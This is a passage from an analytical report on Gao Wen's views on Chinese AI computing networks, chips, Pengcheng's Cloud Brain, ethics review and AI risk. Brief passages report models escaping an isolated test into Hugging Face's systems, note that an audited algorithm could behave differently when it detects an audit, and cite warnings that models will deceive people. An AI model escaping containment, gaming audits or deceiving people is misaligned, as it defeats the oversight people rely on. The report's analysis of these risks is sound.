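Gao wants China to supply computing power the way it supplies electricity. In his 2025 *People's Daily* essay, he calls computing power a key productive force, as important as electricity and waterworks. He asks for more AI computing centres, a gradually rising share of Chinese hardware in them, and one national network to connect them. Users would then buy from a single market at prices ordinary companies could afford.

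The comparison makes economic sense up to a point. A supercomputer, like a power station, is expensive to build and earns nothing while idle, and few of its users need it all day. Sharing it lets a university train a model without buying thousands of chips.

But units of computing, unlike kilowatt-hours, aren't interchangeable. Shenzhen's plan for 2024 and 2025, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, sets separate targets for AI computing, general computing and supercomputing, which it counts in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic respectively. A 16-bit number carries only three or four significant digits. That is enough for most of the work of training a neural network but not for many scientific simulations, so a city can't simply add the totals. Chips also differ in memory and software, and a program written for one may not run on another.

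Others made the same comparison. *算力网：新基建背景下的分布式系统*, a 2024 China Computer Federation report by Guo Deke (郭得科), Peng Xiaohui (彭晓晖) and colleagues, had already called computing the next key productive force after heat and electricity. In 2023 the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies had set yearly targets for computing in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. In April 2026 the Politburo listed the computing network among six national networks, alongside the power grid and the water network, according to a conference announcement, 今日热点网's *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026). The leaders have therefore adopted the idea, but it was too common by then to trace to Gao.

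In mid-September 2026 Gao said that whether Chinese AI can develop, and how far people can apply it, depends on how much the computing network can support. Yu Jiansheng, who helped organise the conference where Gao spoke, reported this in Sootoo's *充分凝聚行业合力，助推算力网国家战略落地* (2026). In 2023 Gao had attributed more than 60% of a model's intelligence to data. He may have changed his mind, but the 2026 conference was about computing networks and his laboratory was one of its hosts.

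### Chinese chips and American controls

The essay lists computing resources among China's weaknesses, along with theory and talent. Gao wants domestic substitutes for foreign AI chips, and he also wants researchers to explore new designs:

- Reconfigurable chips change the connections between their circuits to suit the task.
- Compute-in-memory chips (存算一体) do arithmetic where they store the data.
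- "Ultra-large-specification" chips with high computing power are the vaguest item. He probably means chips bigger than the usual size.

Computing in memory is attractive because it moves less data. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that fetching a 32-bit number from main memory took over 100 times as much energy as multiplying two such numbers. Reducing that movement could make up for some of what China lacks in advanced manufacturing. Shenzhen now funds work on computing both in and near memory under *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划*, the city's research plan for key industries. But these designs are much less proven than ordinary AI chips, and Gao does not estimate what they could achieve.

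American export controls give him a strong reason to want domestic substitutes. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. In May 2020 it extended its rules to foreign factories that use American equipment, and that September TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured Huawei's Ascend 910, stopped supplying Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips, and of machines for making advanced chips, to all of China. It tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024, then loosened them somewhat in January 2026 by agreeing to consider licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case.

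Pengcheng Laboratory faces a separate restriction because it was added to the US Entity List in January 2025. Exporters need a licence to send it goods covered by the rules, and it stays on the list until the Commerce Department publishes a rule removing it. Easier terms for other Chinese buyers would therefore not automatically help Gao's laboratory.

A computing centre that buys slower Chinese chips needs more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work. But a country that expects its foreign supplier to cut it off may reasonably accept this.

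### Three generations of Cloud Brain

The laboratory contributes Pengcheng Cloud Brain to the supply of computing power. Chinese sources measure its capacity in "P", short for petaflops, or 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second.

| | Cloud Brain I | Cloud Brain II | Cloud Brain III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2018 | 2020 | trial operation from October 2026 |
| AI chips | Nvidia V100 | Huawei Ascend 910 | Chinese, model unclear |
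| AI processors | roughly 800 (estimate) | 4,096 | unclear |
| Peak speed | 100P | 1,000P | 10,000P now, 16,000P planned |
| Precision | 16-bit | 16-bit | probably 16-bit |

Nanfang Daily's *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026) gives the speeds of the first two machines and the planned speed of the third. The estimate of 800 processors is the speed of the first machine divided by the V100's peak of 125 trillion operations per second.

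Cloud Brain II has had the most outside use. According to Nanfang Daily, the laboratory offers 70% of its machine time to outsiders, who have used it to train nearly a thousand Chinese AI models. The newspaper also cites a statistic that each extra point on an index of computing power brings 0.17% more GDP. The statistic is weak evidence for building more machines, because richer economies also buy more computers.

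Cloud Brain III uses a Chinese "supernode" design, which links many chips so closely that they work almost like one machine. The laboratory put 10,000P of it into trial operation in October (睿思网, *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行*, 2026) and intends it for training Chinese models and for AI research in the sciences. In June, Cailian Press said the finished machine would be the largest at any single site in China (财联社, *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首*, 2026). A month later, Sugon exhibited a cluster with 100,000 Chinese AI cards (China Daily, *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power*, 2026). To match 16,000P, each card in that cluster would need to perform only 160 trillion operations per second, fewer than the Ascend 910 could already perform in 2019.

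16,000P compares even less well with systems abroad. At 16-bit precision, it is about the nominal speed of 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In March 2024, Meta announced two clusters with more than 24,000 H100s each.

The machines' benchmark records are weak evidence of how fast they train models. In June 2026 Cloud Brain III came first on the IO500 list, which measures how fast a system reads, writes and organises files, with a score of 603,334. Fast storage helps a system handle large datasets and save its progress during training. But Cailian Press gives the storage system's bandwidth as over 100 terabytes per second, and a full saved state of a trillion-parameter model might take up 16 terabytes, so storage at that speed would hardly delay training. Cloud Brain has also led AIPerf500, a ranking of AI computers, but researchers from Pengcheng and Tsinghua developed the benchmark behind it.

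### The 2026 prize

On 8 July 2026 the Cloud Brain project won a first prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award. It was one of 13 first prizes in that category, which rank below three special prizes. The project's full name translates as "Pengcheng Cloud Brain ultra-large-scale domestic intelligent computing system and industrialisation project". Pengcheng led it with Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University, the AI company iFlytek and the three state telecoms operators, as Zhong Zhe (钟哲) and colleagues (2026) reported in *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓，广东这些高校和单位传捷报！*

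The prize was mainly for Cloud Brain II and the industry that grew up around it. Feng Xixi (丰西西), Li Qiuling (黎秋玲) and colleagues (2026) write in *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓* that the engineering problems were connecting the chips, scheduling work across the cluster and writing the software. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) adds that 25 computing centres in cities such as Beijing and Wuhan followed the project's lead, that iFlytek, China Mobile and others built more than ten clusters of at least 10,000 Ascend chips each, and that total shipments of the chips passed one million.

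If these figures are right, the project's greatest effect was to create customers for Huawei. Chips are hard to sell without software or experienced users, and Pengcheng supplied both early on. This early support is a better argument for public investment than the machine's speed.

Shenzhen Special Zone Daily also calls Cloud Brain II's storage and computing "internationally leading" but its parallel training "internationally advanced", one grade lower in Chinese technical appraisals. It describes the machine as entirely domestic, but TSMC manufactured the Huawei-designed chips, and American rules later cut off that supply.

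### What the machines can do

PanGu-α, the laboratory's 2021 language model, shows what these speeds mean in practice. For its 200 billion parameters and roughly 40 billion training tokens, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10²² operations.

Pengcheng and Huawei used 2,048 Ascend 910 chips, each with a peak of 256 trillion operations per second, for a combined peak of about 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. No large cluster reaches its peak in training, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the chips ran at 30% of peak, they did about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, and training took around 305,000 seconds, or 3.5 days. At 15%, it would have taken a week.

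Training on the 4 trillion tokens that DeepMind's rule recommends for a model of this size would have taken the same chips almost a year. The finished Cloud Brain III could do it in about 12 days at the same 30%. An institution can repeat a 12-day run when something goes wrong, which is hardly possible if each attempt takes a year.

Even so, the finished machine would provide less than 1% of China's AI computing capacity, which 今日热点网 puts at 2,185,000P in June 2026. Gao's larger plan is to connect the rest of that capacity.

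### How the network is supposed to work

The laboratory announced its China Computing Network in May 2022 and switched on the first phase a month later, with Cloud Brain as the main node. The network linked more than 20 public centres with a combined 2,300P of computing power. By July 2026 it had over 40 clusters in more than 20 cities, according to Nanfang Daily.

The network is part of a broader government effort. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for linking computing centres, sets 2026 as the deadline for common standards and identifiers, and 2028 for connecting most of the country's public computing. A companion plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, sets out how the regional and industry nodes should operate. In outline, a job would go through the following steps:

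1. A computing centre registers with a node, which gives its resources a standard code.
2. The node connects to the centre through a common interface and shares information about it with the national node.
3. A customer describes the job. The node searches for suitable machines and recommends some of them.
4. The node helps send the data to the chosen centre and dispatches the job.
5. The customer pays through the node's trading service, while another system monitors the centre for security problems.

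Sending the data once is fairly easy. PanGu-α's 1.1 terabytes of training text would take about 15 minutes over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second. Matching a customer to a centre is harder, because the node has to take into account whether the centre's chips can run the customer's software and how long the queue is, as well as the centre's nominal speed.

To charge for computing power, sellers must decide what to count. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, proposes a unit like the kilowatt-hour. In an interview with China Securities Journal (中国证券报, 2026), *从一度电到“一度算力”*, he defines it as 312 trillion operations per second for one hour and prices it at 18 yuan. That speed is the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's A100 chip. Training PanGu-α would use about 43,000 units and cost about 770,000 yuan if the seller charged only for useful operations. If the seller charged for the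 chips' full capacity and they ran at 30% of it, the bill would be more than three times as high. A national market would have to settle which of the two customers pay for.

### Why distance matters

Gao describes the network's development in three steps. In the first, users can see all the available computing power in one place and in real time. In the second, they can submit a job through a telecoms operator or other supplier and have it run on machines in different places. In the third, distant machines work on a job together and people use computing as they use electricity. According to Sootoo, he said in September 2026 that China was still in the first step and slowly moving towards the second. He named connection speed, delay and scheduling across different chips among the obstacles.

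Training one model at two sites can be slow because the sites must exchange so much data. Suppose each site has a full copy of PanGu-α and 2,048 Ascend chips, and processes 4 million tokens before the two compare results. That takes about 30 seconds at 30% of peak speed. Each site must then send the other its proposed changes to all 200 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that is 400 gigabytes, which takes 32 seconds to send over a line that carries 100 gigabits per second. If the chips wait for the exchange, the two sites together process about as much text per minute as one site would, despite the added cost of the second.

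A faster line would solve this part of the problem. Yicai (第一财经, 2026) reported in *一体化算力网国产生态联盟迎来新成员* that researchers at a Shanghai forum in July 2026 presented a platform for testing direct fibre links of "100T" over 1,000 kilometres. If that means 100 terabits per second, the exchange would take a thirtieth of a second.

Delay is harder to reduce, because light in a fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. One common way to train a model too big for a single chip is to split each layer among several chips, which then exchange results four times per layer. A model with 64 layers needs 256 exchanges, which over that distance add at least 1.3 seconds of waiting for each small batch of text. Inside one building the same 256 exchanges take milliseconds in total, so engineers keep such splitting within a site.

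Sites can also communicate less. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that separate groups of chips could train a language model well while exchanging updates about 500 times less often. Their models had at most 400 million parameters, so the method may not work as well for the largest ones.

Pengcheng has shown more progress in listing and connecting machines than in making them train together. According to Webull, an investors' news feed, Gao said in July 2026 that the first step was 70% complete and that 70% of the country's computing resources were in a live database, which the laboratory supplies to the National Data Administration. The number of connected centres shows how many machines users might reach, but not how fast those machines would train one model.

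DoNews's *高文院士详解中国算力网三阶段发展路径* (2026), a brief on the same talk, says that Gao expects the second step to take five years and the third more than ten. A language model wrote the brief, so the numbers need confirmation. If they are right, Gao gave a rough date for the network, which he has not done for AGI in his main signed texts. The network would also not be finished until the late 2030s at the earliest, so companies that want to build the strongest models before then would have to put most of their chips in one place.

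### Idle centres and incompatible chips

China built many AI computing centres quickly after ChatGPT, and some found few customers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, by Chinese news outlets' estimates, up to 80% of the new computing resources were unused. In July 2025 Reuters put the centres' utilisation at 20% to 30% and linked the government's plans for a network to the surplus. These reports are a problem for Gao's plan, since he called for more centres as well as a network in his 2025 essay.

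The situation has improved by one measure. 今日热点网 reports that 71.4% of China's data-centre rack space was occupied in June 2026. But chips in occupied racks may sit idle. Fang told China Securities Journal that most customers rarely use more than 20% of their graphics chips' capacity in a single line of business, unless they develop large models themselves. He sells a service meant to solve this problem, so he has a reason to emphasise it. He also said that high-performance computing was still scarce. It can be scarce even while many chips are idle, because a developer who needs 10,000 fast chips in one building can't use spare ones scattered over fifty cities.

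Gao's supporters can reply that idle machines are a reason to build the network. If ten companies each need 100 chips for a randomly chosen fifth of the time, they have to buy 1,000 chips to work separately, but 500 shared chips would meet demand more than 99% of the time, because it is rare for more than five companies to need chips at once. The saving shrinks if everyone wants the chips during office hours, but many training jobs can run at night.

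That only works if each company's software runs on the shared chips. Yicai says the industry's main question has moved from whether a given Chinese chip works to whether different chips, software and centres can work together. A government task list, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, still treated scheduling jobs across regions and different types of chips as a research problem, with targets for 2026. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) also describes cooperation between regions as a pressing challenge.

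Gao's aims of replacing Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones and building a single computing network conflict. Nvidia's customers mostly share one software platform, but replacing Nvidia has given China many chipmakers with their own software. A higher share of Chinese hardware can therefore make the network harder to build, at least until the companies agree on common tools. Gao acknowledges that scheduling across different chips is difficult, but in the essay he treats domestic substitution and the network as if they reinforced each other.

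A network also can't fix a centre's obsolete chips or expensive power, and local governments may build more such centres if they expect to find customers through a national market. I think Gao's case for connecting and sharing machines is stronger than his case for building more, except for large clusters of modern chips, which are scarce.

### The alliance and the research base

Pengcheng is also trying to take the network abroad. At a United Nations AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, its representatives promoted a World Computing Network Alliance (世界算力网联盟) that was still in preparation, and the laboratory said it would invite foreign universities and research institutes to help build it, according to Zhu Hanbin (朱汉斌, 2026) in *鹏城实验室成果亮相2026国际电信联盟全球峰会*. The alliance was already acting under its own name on 19 July, when it joined a Chinese group that works on making domestic chips compatible,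 together with Huawei's Ascend and seven other chip brands.

That membership makes sense for solving the software problem, but it is heavily Chinese for a body with "World" in its name. Foreign partners would bring users and support for Chinese technical standards. The Entity List doesn't forbid them to join an alliance with Pengcheng, though universities that handle American technology may be cautious about working with a listed laboratory.

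In his speech to the Shanghai science forum on 13 September 2026, Gao called for a national AI base for research that would combine computing clusters with large scientific datasets and automated laboratories. According to Sun and Zheng's account of the speech, AI would speed up the whole research process, from mining data and running models to improving experiments.

The automated laboratories matter because faster computers don't make experiments faster. If computing takes up 30% of a project's time, even an infinitely fast computer leaves the other 70%. A robot that can run the next experiment overnight and return the results to the model shortens the larger part. This would work best in fields such as chemistry and materials science, where many experiments are short and easy to repeat, and would help much less with a clinical trial that has to follow patients for years.

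Gao's other three proposals in the speech were about how to organise research. He wanted scientists to move back and forth between theory and application instead of working only to publish papers. He wanted more varied funding, including quick grants, long-term support and prizes for solving set problems. He also wanted a shorter path from the laboratory to the factory. He said the new research base should be part of an "independent and controllable" system of innovation.

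## Which AI risks does he name in public, and what remedies does he propose?

The AI risks that Gao raises under his own name are mostly ones that regulators already deal with. In his 2025 *People's Daily* essay, he lists data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. He doesn't mention people losing control of AI, AI deceiving them, or catastrophe, although he co-signed a 2021 paper that warned of all three. But in his long 2023 article, he himself asked China to study the dangers of AGI.

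### The risks in the 2025 essay

Gao discusses risk in one paragraph, on the last of the six tasks the essay sets for China. His list of risks is open-ended, closing with 等 ("and so on"). China already had rules on these problems by then. Its July 2023 regulation on generative AI required developers to prevent discrimination and to respect privacy and intellectual property.

He adds that the development of AI must be "secure" and "controllable", two words Xi used in 2018. But he uses "controllable" in the same sentence as the four ordinary problems, so the word is weak evidence that he was thinking of an AI that resists its operators.

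The 2025 essay leaves out other risks besides extreme ones. Its four problems all appear in the 2021 ethics paper, in which Liu, Yang and Gao also discuss lethal autonomous weapons, forged videos, unemployment and hackers who break into household cameras. None of these is in the essay, where Gao says of employment only that AI creates jobs. He evidently cut the subject of risk down to a few familiar examples, and loss of control was one of many things he left out.

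### What he wants done about them

Gao asks for "agile governance" (敏捷治理), under which officials revise rules quickly as a technology changes instead of trying to settle everything in advance. He wants policy to stay flexible and leave institutions enough room to develop. The term isn't his own. A government committee listed it among eight principles for AI in 2019, and the party and the State Council made it a general requirement for science in their 2022 opinions on the ethics of science and technology (关于加强科技伦理治理的意见).

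Agile governance works well when people can see a harm and undo most of it, but much less well when nobody can reverse the harm. If courts find that AI companies have used authors' work unfairly, for example, the government can change the rules and make the companies pay. But a developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous. And if early tests reveal little about how an AGI will behave later, as the 2021 AGI paper argues, officials who wait for signs of trouble before tightening the rules may act too late.

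Gao also wants research on preventing risks and on "using technology to supervise technology" (以技术监管技术). Xi used almost the same phrase in an April 2016 speech on cybersecurity. The idea is sensible because a chatbot gives millions of answers a day, too many for any team of inspectors to read, but a program could scan them all and pass the suspicious ones to people.

Finally, he calls for thorough research into the basic principles of large models and into strategies for controlling their risks. This is his most interesting remedy because it goes beyond the risks he lists. Knowing how a neural network works inside would help a great deal in finding out whether a model was deceiving its users, though it isn't needed to settle a copyright dispute. This remedy is also the closest to those in the 2021 AGI paper.

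Gao wants China to "participate in and lead" the global governance of AI, but he doesn't propose a treaty, an inspection system or a limit on what developers may build. Elsewhere in the essay, he gives more specific advice about international work on technical standards, a field in which he has far more experience.

### Ethics review

In November 2023 Gao published an article titled *科技伦理审查为科技向善保驾护航* (roughly, "Ethics review safeguards the use of science for good"). The title shows that he supports ethics review, but it doesn't mention AI or any particular risk.

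The timing suggests that he was explaining new rules. On 8 October the science ministry had published its trial measures for ethics review (科技伦理审查办法（试行）, 2023), issued jointly with nine other bodies, including Gao's own academy and the science commission of the Central Military Commission. The measures require organisations that do sensitive research in fields such as medicine or AI to have a committee that reviews projects before they start. The committee can ask for changes or refuse permission, and must normally recheck approved projects at least once a year.

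Seven kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts. Three of them involve AI:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

The last of these is closest to the concerns in the 2021 AGI paper, but it would apply equally to a driverless lorry and to a machine with its own aims.

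Ethics review is consistent with the 2021 ethics paper Gao had already signed, which calls research the first line of defence and recommends ethics committees at the national level, in each industry and in research institutions. The paper also calls for ethicists to influence a technology while engineers are still developing it, instead of criticising the finished product. This is harder with large models than with most research. A committee can examine the data and the purpose before training begins, but Gao says that large models acquire abilities their developers didn't expect. The yearly checks therefore matter more than the first approval, but AI can change a lot between them.

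The government has since extended the system. A draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* requires companies and universities that create AI to set up ethics committees or hire outside ones. According to CSET's summary of its translation of the draft, the committees must confirm that the technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The government released a final trial version in April 2026. Chinese officials and scientists who recommend ethics review may therefore mean political supervision as well as protection from harm.

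As a deputy to the National People's Congress, Gao could also have submitted suggestions on his own or a bill as part of a group of 30 deputies. No proposal by Gao on AI security is known, but deputies make thousands of suggestions a year and many never become public.

In May 2025 Gao returned to ethics at a forum on China's cultural strength. He called cultural values a compass for AI development and said that integrating culture into AI could make it a valuable partner for society (Li, 2025, *Cultural values build heart of AI*). This sounds a little like the 2021 AGI paper's proposal to give machines human values. But he may well have meant that Chinese AI should reflect Chinese culture, since he was speaking at a forum on culture and had complained in 2023 that models trained mostly on foreign text "think in English". Li doesn't report how Gao would put values into a model or whose values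 he would choose.

### Auditing financial AI

Pengcheng Laboratory has built a prototype that monitors AI making financial decisions, a small example of technology supervising technology. The laboratory showed it at the United Nations AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, and it won a first prize in the "AI for Good" competition of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Zhu Hanbin reports that the system identifies risky conditions, summarises how an algorithm behaves and checks whether its decisions obey logical constraints. Regulators can then audit the algorithm and receive warnings of unusual behaviour.

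They can do this without seeing the owner's trading strategy or the model's parameters, which makes the idea practical because an investment firm would strongly resist disclosing either. For example, if a fund may not hold more than 10% of its assets in one company's shares, a monitor can add up the trades and raise an alarm at 10%, regardless of why the algorithm bought the shares.

The same design limits what regulators can learn. Zhu writes that the system makes "black-box" decisions explainable, but a program without access to a model's parameters can only describe its behaviour from outside and can't inspect the calculations that produced a decision. The program also can't enforce unwritten rules, so if several trading algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, each might satisfy every constraint while customers paid too much. An algorithm that behaved differently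 when it detected an audit could also pass, which is the weakness of testing that the 2021 AGI paper describes.

False alarms are another difficulty. If 100 out of a million decisions are harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. Zhu gives no error rates for the prototype.

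The prototype resembles the monitor that the 2021 AGI paper proposed. It watches and warns, but Zhu doesn't mention whether it can stop a decision. Financial rules are also much easier to write down than human values. Zhu doesn't quote Gao or describe his part in the project. The laboratory's other two exhibits were a 6G base station and a translation platform, so the prototype is weak evidence that AI risk is a priority there.

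### Why did the warnings disappear?

The influence of Gao's co-authors explains part of the difference between the 2021 AGI paper and the 2025 essay. The AGI paper's argument seems to come mainly from Huang Tiejun. The 2025 essay is much closer to the ethics paper, and Gao may have had more in common with that paper's authors. But the influence of co-authors can't explain why Gao asked for research on the dangers of AGI in a 2023 article he signed alone, unless Huang or his colleagues supplied that passage too.

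There is little evidence that Gao changed his mind. He put his name to both kinds of warning on the same day in 2021, so he didn't move from one to the other. He still thought the dangers of AGI were worth studying in 2023, and he has never publicly said that he was wrong to worry. AI also became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, which is unlikely to have made him worry less.

His audience is a better explanation, though not simply because it was Chinese. The 2021 papers were also for Chinese readers, but those readers were engineers and policy specialists, while *People's Daily* is for officials and party members everywhere. Chinese scientists do discuss severe risks in the ordinary press. *人工智能安全风险凸显*, a China News Service report by Zhao Jiahong (招嘉虹), Liu Yuan (刘远) and Kong Renyuan (孔任远) (2026), describes a forum in Beijing on 25 July 2026 at which the roboticist Chen Xiaoping warned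 of public disasters if intelligent infrastructure failed. Zeng Yi, a specialist in AI ethics, said that his team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and had seen fewer than 30 of them in large models, and he concluded that many risks hadn't yet come to light.

However, the forum took place 17 months after Gao's essay. The reporters connect the forum with news that two OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then, loss of control was in the news, and scientists could discuss it without seeming to speculate.

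The essay's genre doesn't fully explain why Gao leaves out the loss of human control over AI, because party writers don't have to avoid the subject. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, called for AI to stay under human control, so Gao could have quoted Xi on the subject in a column devoted to explaining Xi's ideas. In September 2024 a national standards committee went further and published a framework that mentioned a future AI competing with humans for control. On 17 July 2026, too late to affect Gao's essay, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control and asked for better measures against losing control of it, Xinhua reported.

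The essay's theme probably influenced which risks he named more than any prohibition did. Its title is about seizing a historic opportunity, most of its six tasks are about building things, and only one paragraph covers risks. With so little space, he would naturally pick examples his readers knew. This also explains why he left out unemployment and forged videos, which a taboo would not explain.

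A detailed, signed article by Gao on AI security would be better evidence of his views on loss of control. If he wrote one after Xi's speech and still left out that risk, the genre and audience would not easily explain the omission. His September 2026 proposals are weak evidence either way, because they were about how to organise research.

### International statements on extreme risk

Other senior Chinese computer scientists have been much more outspoken. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, warned in June 2025 that once large models are intelligent enough, they will deceive people. He also spoke of "existential risks", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which records both remarks. The 2026 memo is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the danger of superintelligence. It also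 records that Zeng signed two open statements in 2023, one asking for a pause in giant AI experiments and the other on the risk of extinction from AI.

Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, were two of the four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from China and the West agree on joint statements. The group has met five times since October 2023, most recently in London in April 2026, according to AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026). Yao, Zhang and the policy scholar Xue Lan also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, as Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management (清华大学公共管理学院, 2024) reported.

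Gao Wen isn't among the 25 people who wrote the *Science* article. The Gao listed there is Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. Gao Wen also isn't in MIRI's memo, which quotes Chinese officials and scientists who have shown interest in cooperating on AI. If MIRI had known of a strong warning from him, his Politburo lecture would have given it good reason to include him, but the memo is only three pages long. He isn't known to have signed any international statement about extreme risk. However, AIR names only the founders of the Dialogues, so he could have attended a meeting or signed one of the statements without being named.

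Even if it were confirmed that Gao had not signed such statements, that would prove little about his views. People usually sign because an organiser approaches them, and Gao may never have been asked. He directs a state laboratory with military ties, so he may need permission to sign a political document with foreigners, and some organisers may prefer not to invite him. Yao and Zhang, by contrast, work at a university and have spent much of their careers in or with American institutions.

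Suppose a scientist in Gao's position has a 10% chance of signing if he is very worried about extreme risks, and a 1% chance if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, a missing signature multiplies the odds that he is very worried by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which would lower a 50% chance to about 48%. A signature would multiply the odds by ten. The percentages are invented, but a missing signature is similarly weak evidence whenever few people in a group sign.

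Gao might also share the signatories' fears but disagree with their remedies. In London, the scientists warned that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They asked for models to be tested before release and for developers to delay dangerous ones, especially open-weight models. Gao wants the government to support open-source models more. He could accept an exception for dangerous ones, but he hasn't said in his main signed texts which models he would exclude.

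## What do his views show about the beliefs of China's top leaders?

Gao's views are weak evidence of what China's top leaders believe about AI. Inferring their beliefs from his lecture means assuming that he held a particular view in 2018, that he expressed it in the lecture, that the Politburo accepted it and that the members still hold it. Even if each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24% (0.7⁴). The leaders might still agree with Gao if they got the idea elsewhere, but then his lecture would be irrelevant.

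Many of the leaders have also changed since Gao's lecture. Of the 24 people in the Politburo that took office in October 2022, 13 were new. Gao was also one of many lecturers. The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). At that rate, it held about 50 between Gao's lecture and the next one on AI. The lecturers have included historians and lawyers, and the members can't be assumed to share all their opinions.

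### Who influenced whom?

Gao may have informed the leaders, they may have picked him because he suited a policy they already had, or he may have repeated their position afterwards. Each possibility would leave different evidence in the texts.

| What may have happened | Trace it would leave | Gao's case |
|---|---|---|
| Gao informed the leaders | An idea appears in his writing, then in their speeches, but not in earlier party documents | No such idea has come to light |
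| The leaders chose a scientist who suited their policy | The policy is older than the invitation, and other candidates would have given a similar lecture | The AI plan was 15 months old and he had helped draft it |
| Gao repeated the leaders' line | An idea appears in a leader's speech first and in his writing only later | His 2025 essay opens with Xi's words from 2018 |

All three can be true at once. Gao helped draft the plan, the government adopted it, the organisers of the 2018 session had him explain it, and he later quoted Xi on the same subject. That would mean he influenced policy, but as one of several drafters and before he spoke to the Politburo.

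Drafts of the lecture with officials' corrections would be the best evidence, because they would show what Gao proposed and what the party offices added. Without them, one would need to find an unusual idea of Gao's that the leaders took up after the session, since he and Xi's speechwriters had read the same documents and could have taken common ideas from them.

### The "lead goose"

Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI was a strategic technology with a strong "lead goose" effect. More than six years later, Gao quoted that sentence at the start of his essay and attributed it to Xi, as Laoyaoba's reprint shows. In public, then, Gao took the phrase from Xi.

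That does not show who first proposed comparing AI to a lead goose. If party offices had Gao's text before the session, as was usual, Xi's speechwriters could have taken the image from it. Gao would then have been quoting himself in 2025, though he could hardly have said so in a column on Xi's thought. But party language already used "lead goose" for a senior official whose example others follow, so a speechwriter is a more likely source than Gao, an expert on video coding. An article by Gao from before the session that applied the image to AI would change that judgement.

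The phrase has since become a slogan. Huanqiu (环球网), for example, used it in the headline of an article about AI in industry. Because the phrase is so common, a scientist who quotes it needn't have any special connection with the person who said it first.

In another pair of phrases, Gao's version came first and Xi's is nearly identical, but this is weak evidence that Xi borrowed from him. In February 2025 Gao wrote that whoever could 抢占先机、赢得主动 ("seize the first chance and win the initiative") in AI would have more say in the world. Two months later Xi told the Politburo what China had to do to 占领先机、赢得优势 ("take the first chance and win the advantage") in the same field. An earlier date is good evidence of influence only when the wording or the idea is distinctive, and officials use such phrases about almost any kind of competition.

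### Zheng Nanning's lecture in April 2025

Xi's second phrase comes from the Politburo's next study session on AI, held on 25 April 2025. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a computer vision specialist who had co-signed the 2018 review of Chinese AI research with Gao. As in 2018, Xinhua's report has one sentence on the lecturer's explanation and suggestions and is otherwise about Xi. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the report in Chinese and English under the title *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.

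| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The state of AI and where it is heading | Strengthening the development and regulation of AI |
| Self-reliance | Core technologies in China's own hands | The same, with high-end chips and basic software named |
| Applications | A long list of uses | A main theme, with companies leading innovation |
| Risk | Analyse and prevent potential risks | "Unprecedented" risks that need monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
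| Other countries | Little | AI as an "international public good", with help for poorer countries |

Xi's aims for self-reliance had become more specific, which is unsurprising after several years of American restrictions on chips. He also admitted that China was still weak in basic theory and core technologies, in a sentence missing from CSET's translation. Gao had listed theory and computing resources among the country's weaknesses two months before, but Tan Tieniu had told the legislature much the same in 2018.

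On applications, Xi wanted companies to lead an innovation system that also includes universities, research institutes and users. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* treats this as the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of a shift away from the "national teams" of universities and state institutes. It was probably not the first, since the 2022 party congress had already asked for a bigger role for companies in innovation. Gao's laboratory is one of those national teams, so he is an unlikely source of the idea.

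The passage on risk changed the most. The anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk compares it with a document that China's new AI Safety and Development Association had circulated at a summit in Paris that February. The association wanted early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The contributor concludes that China's top leaders were listening to scientists worried about safety, such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

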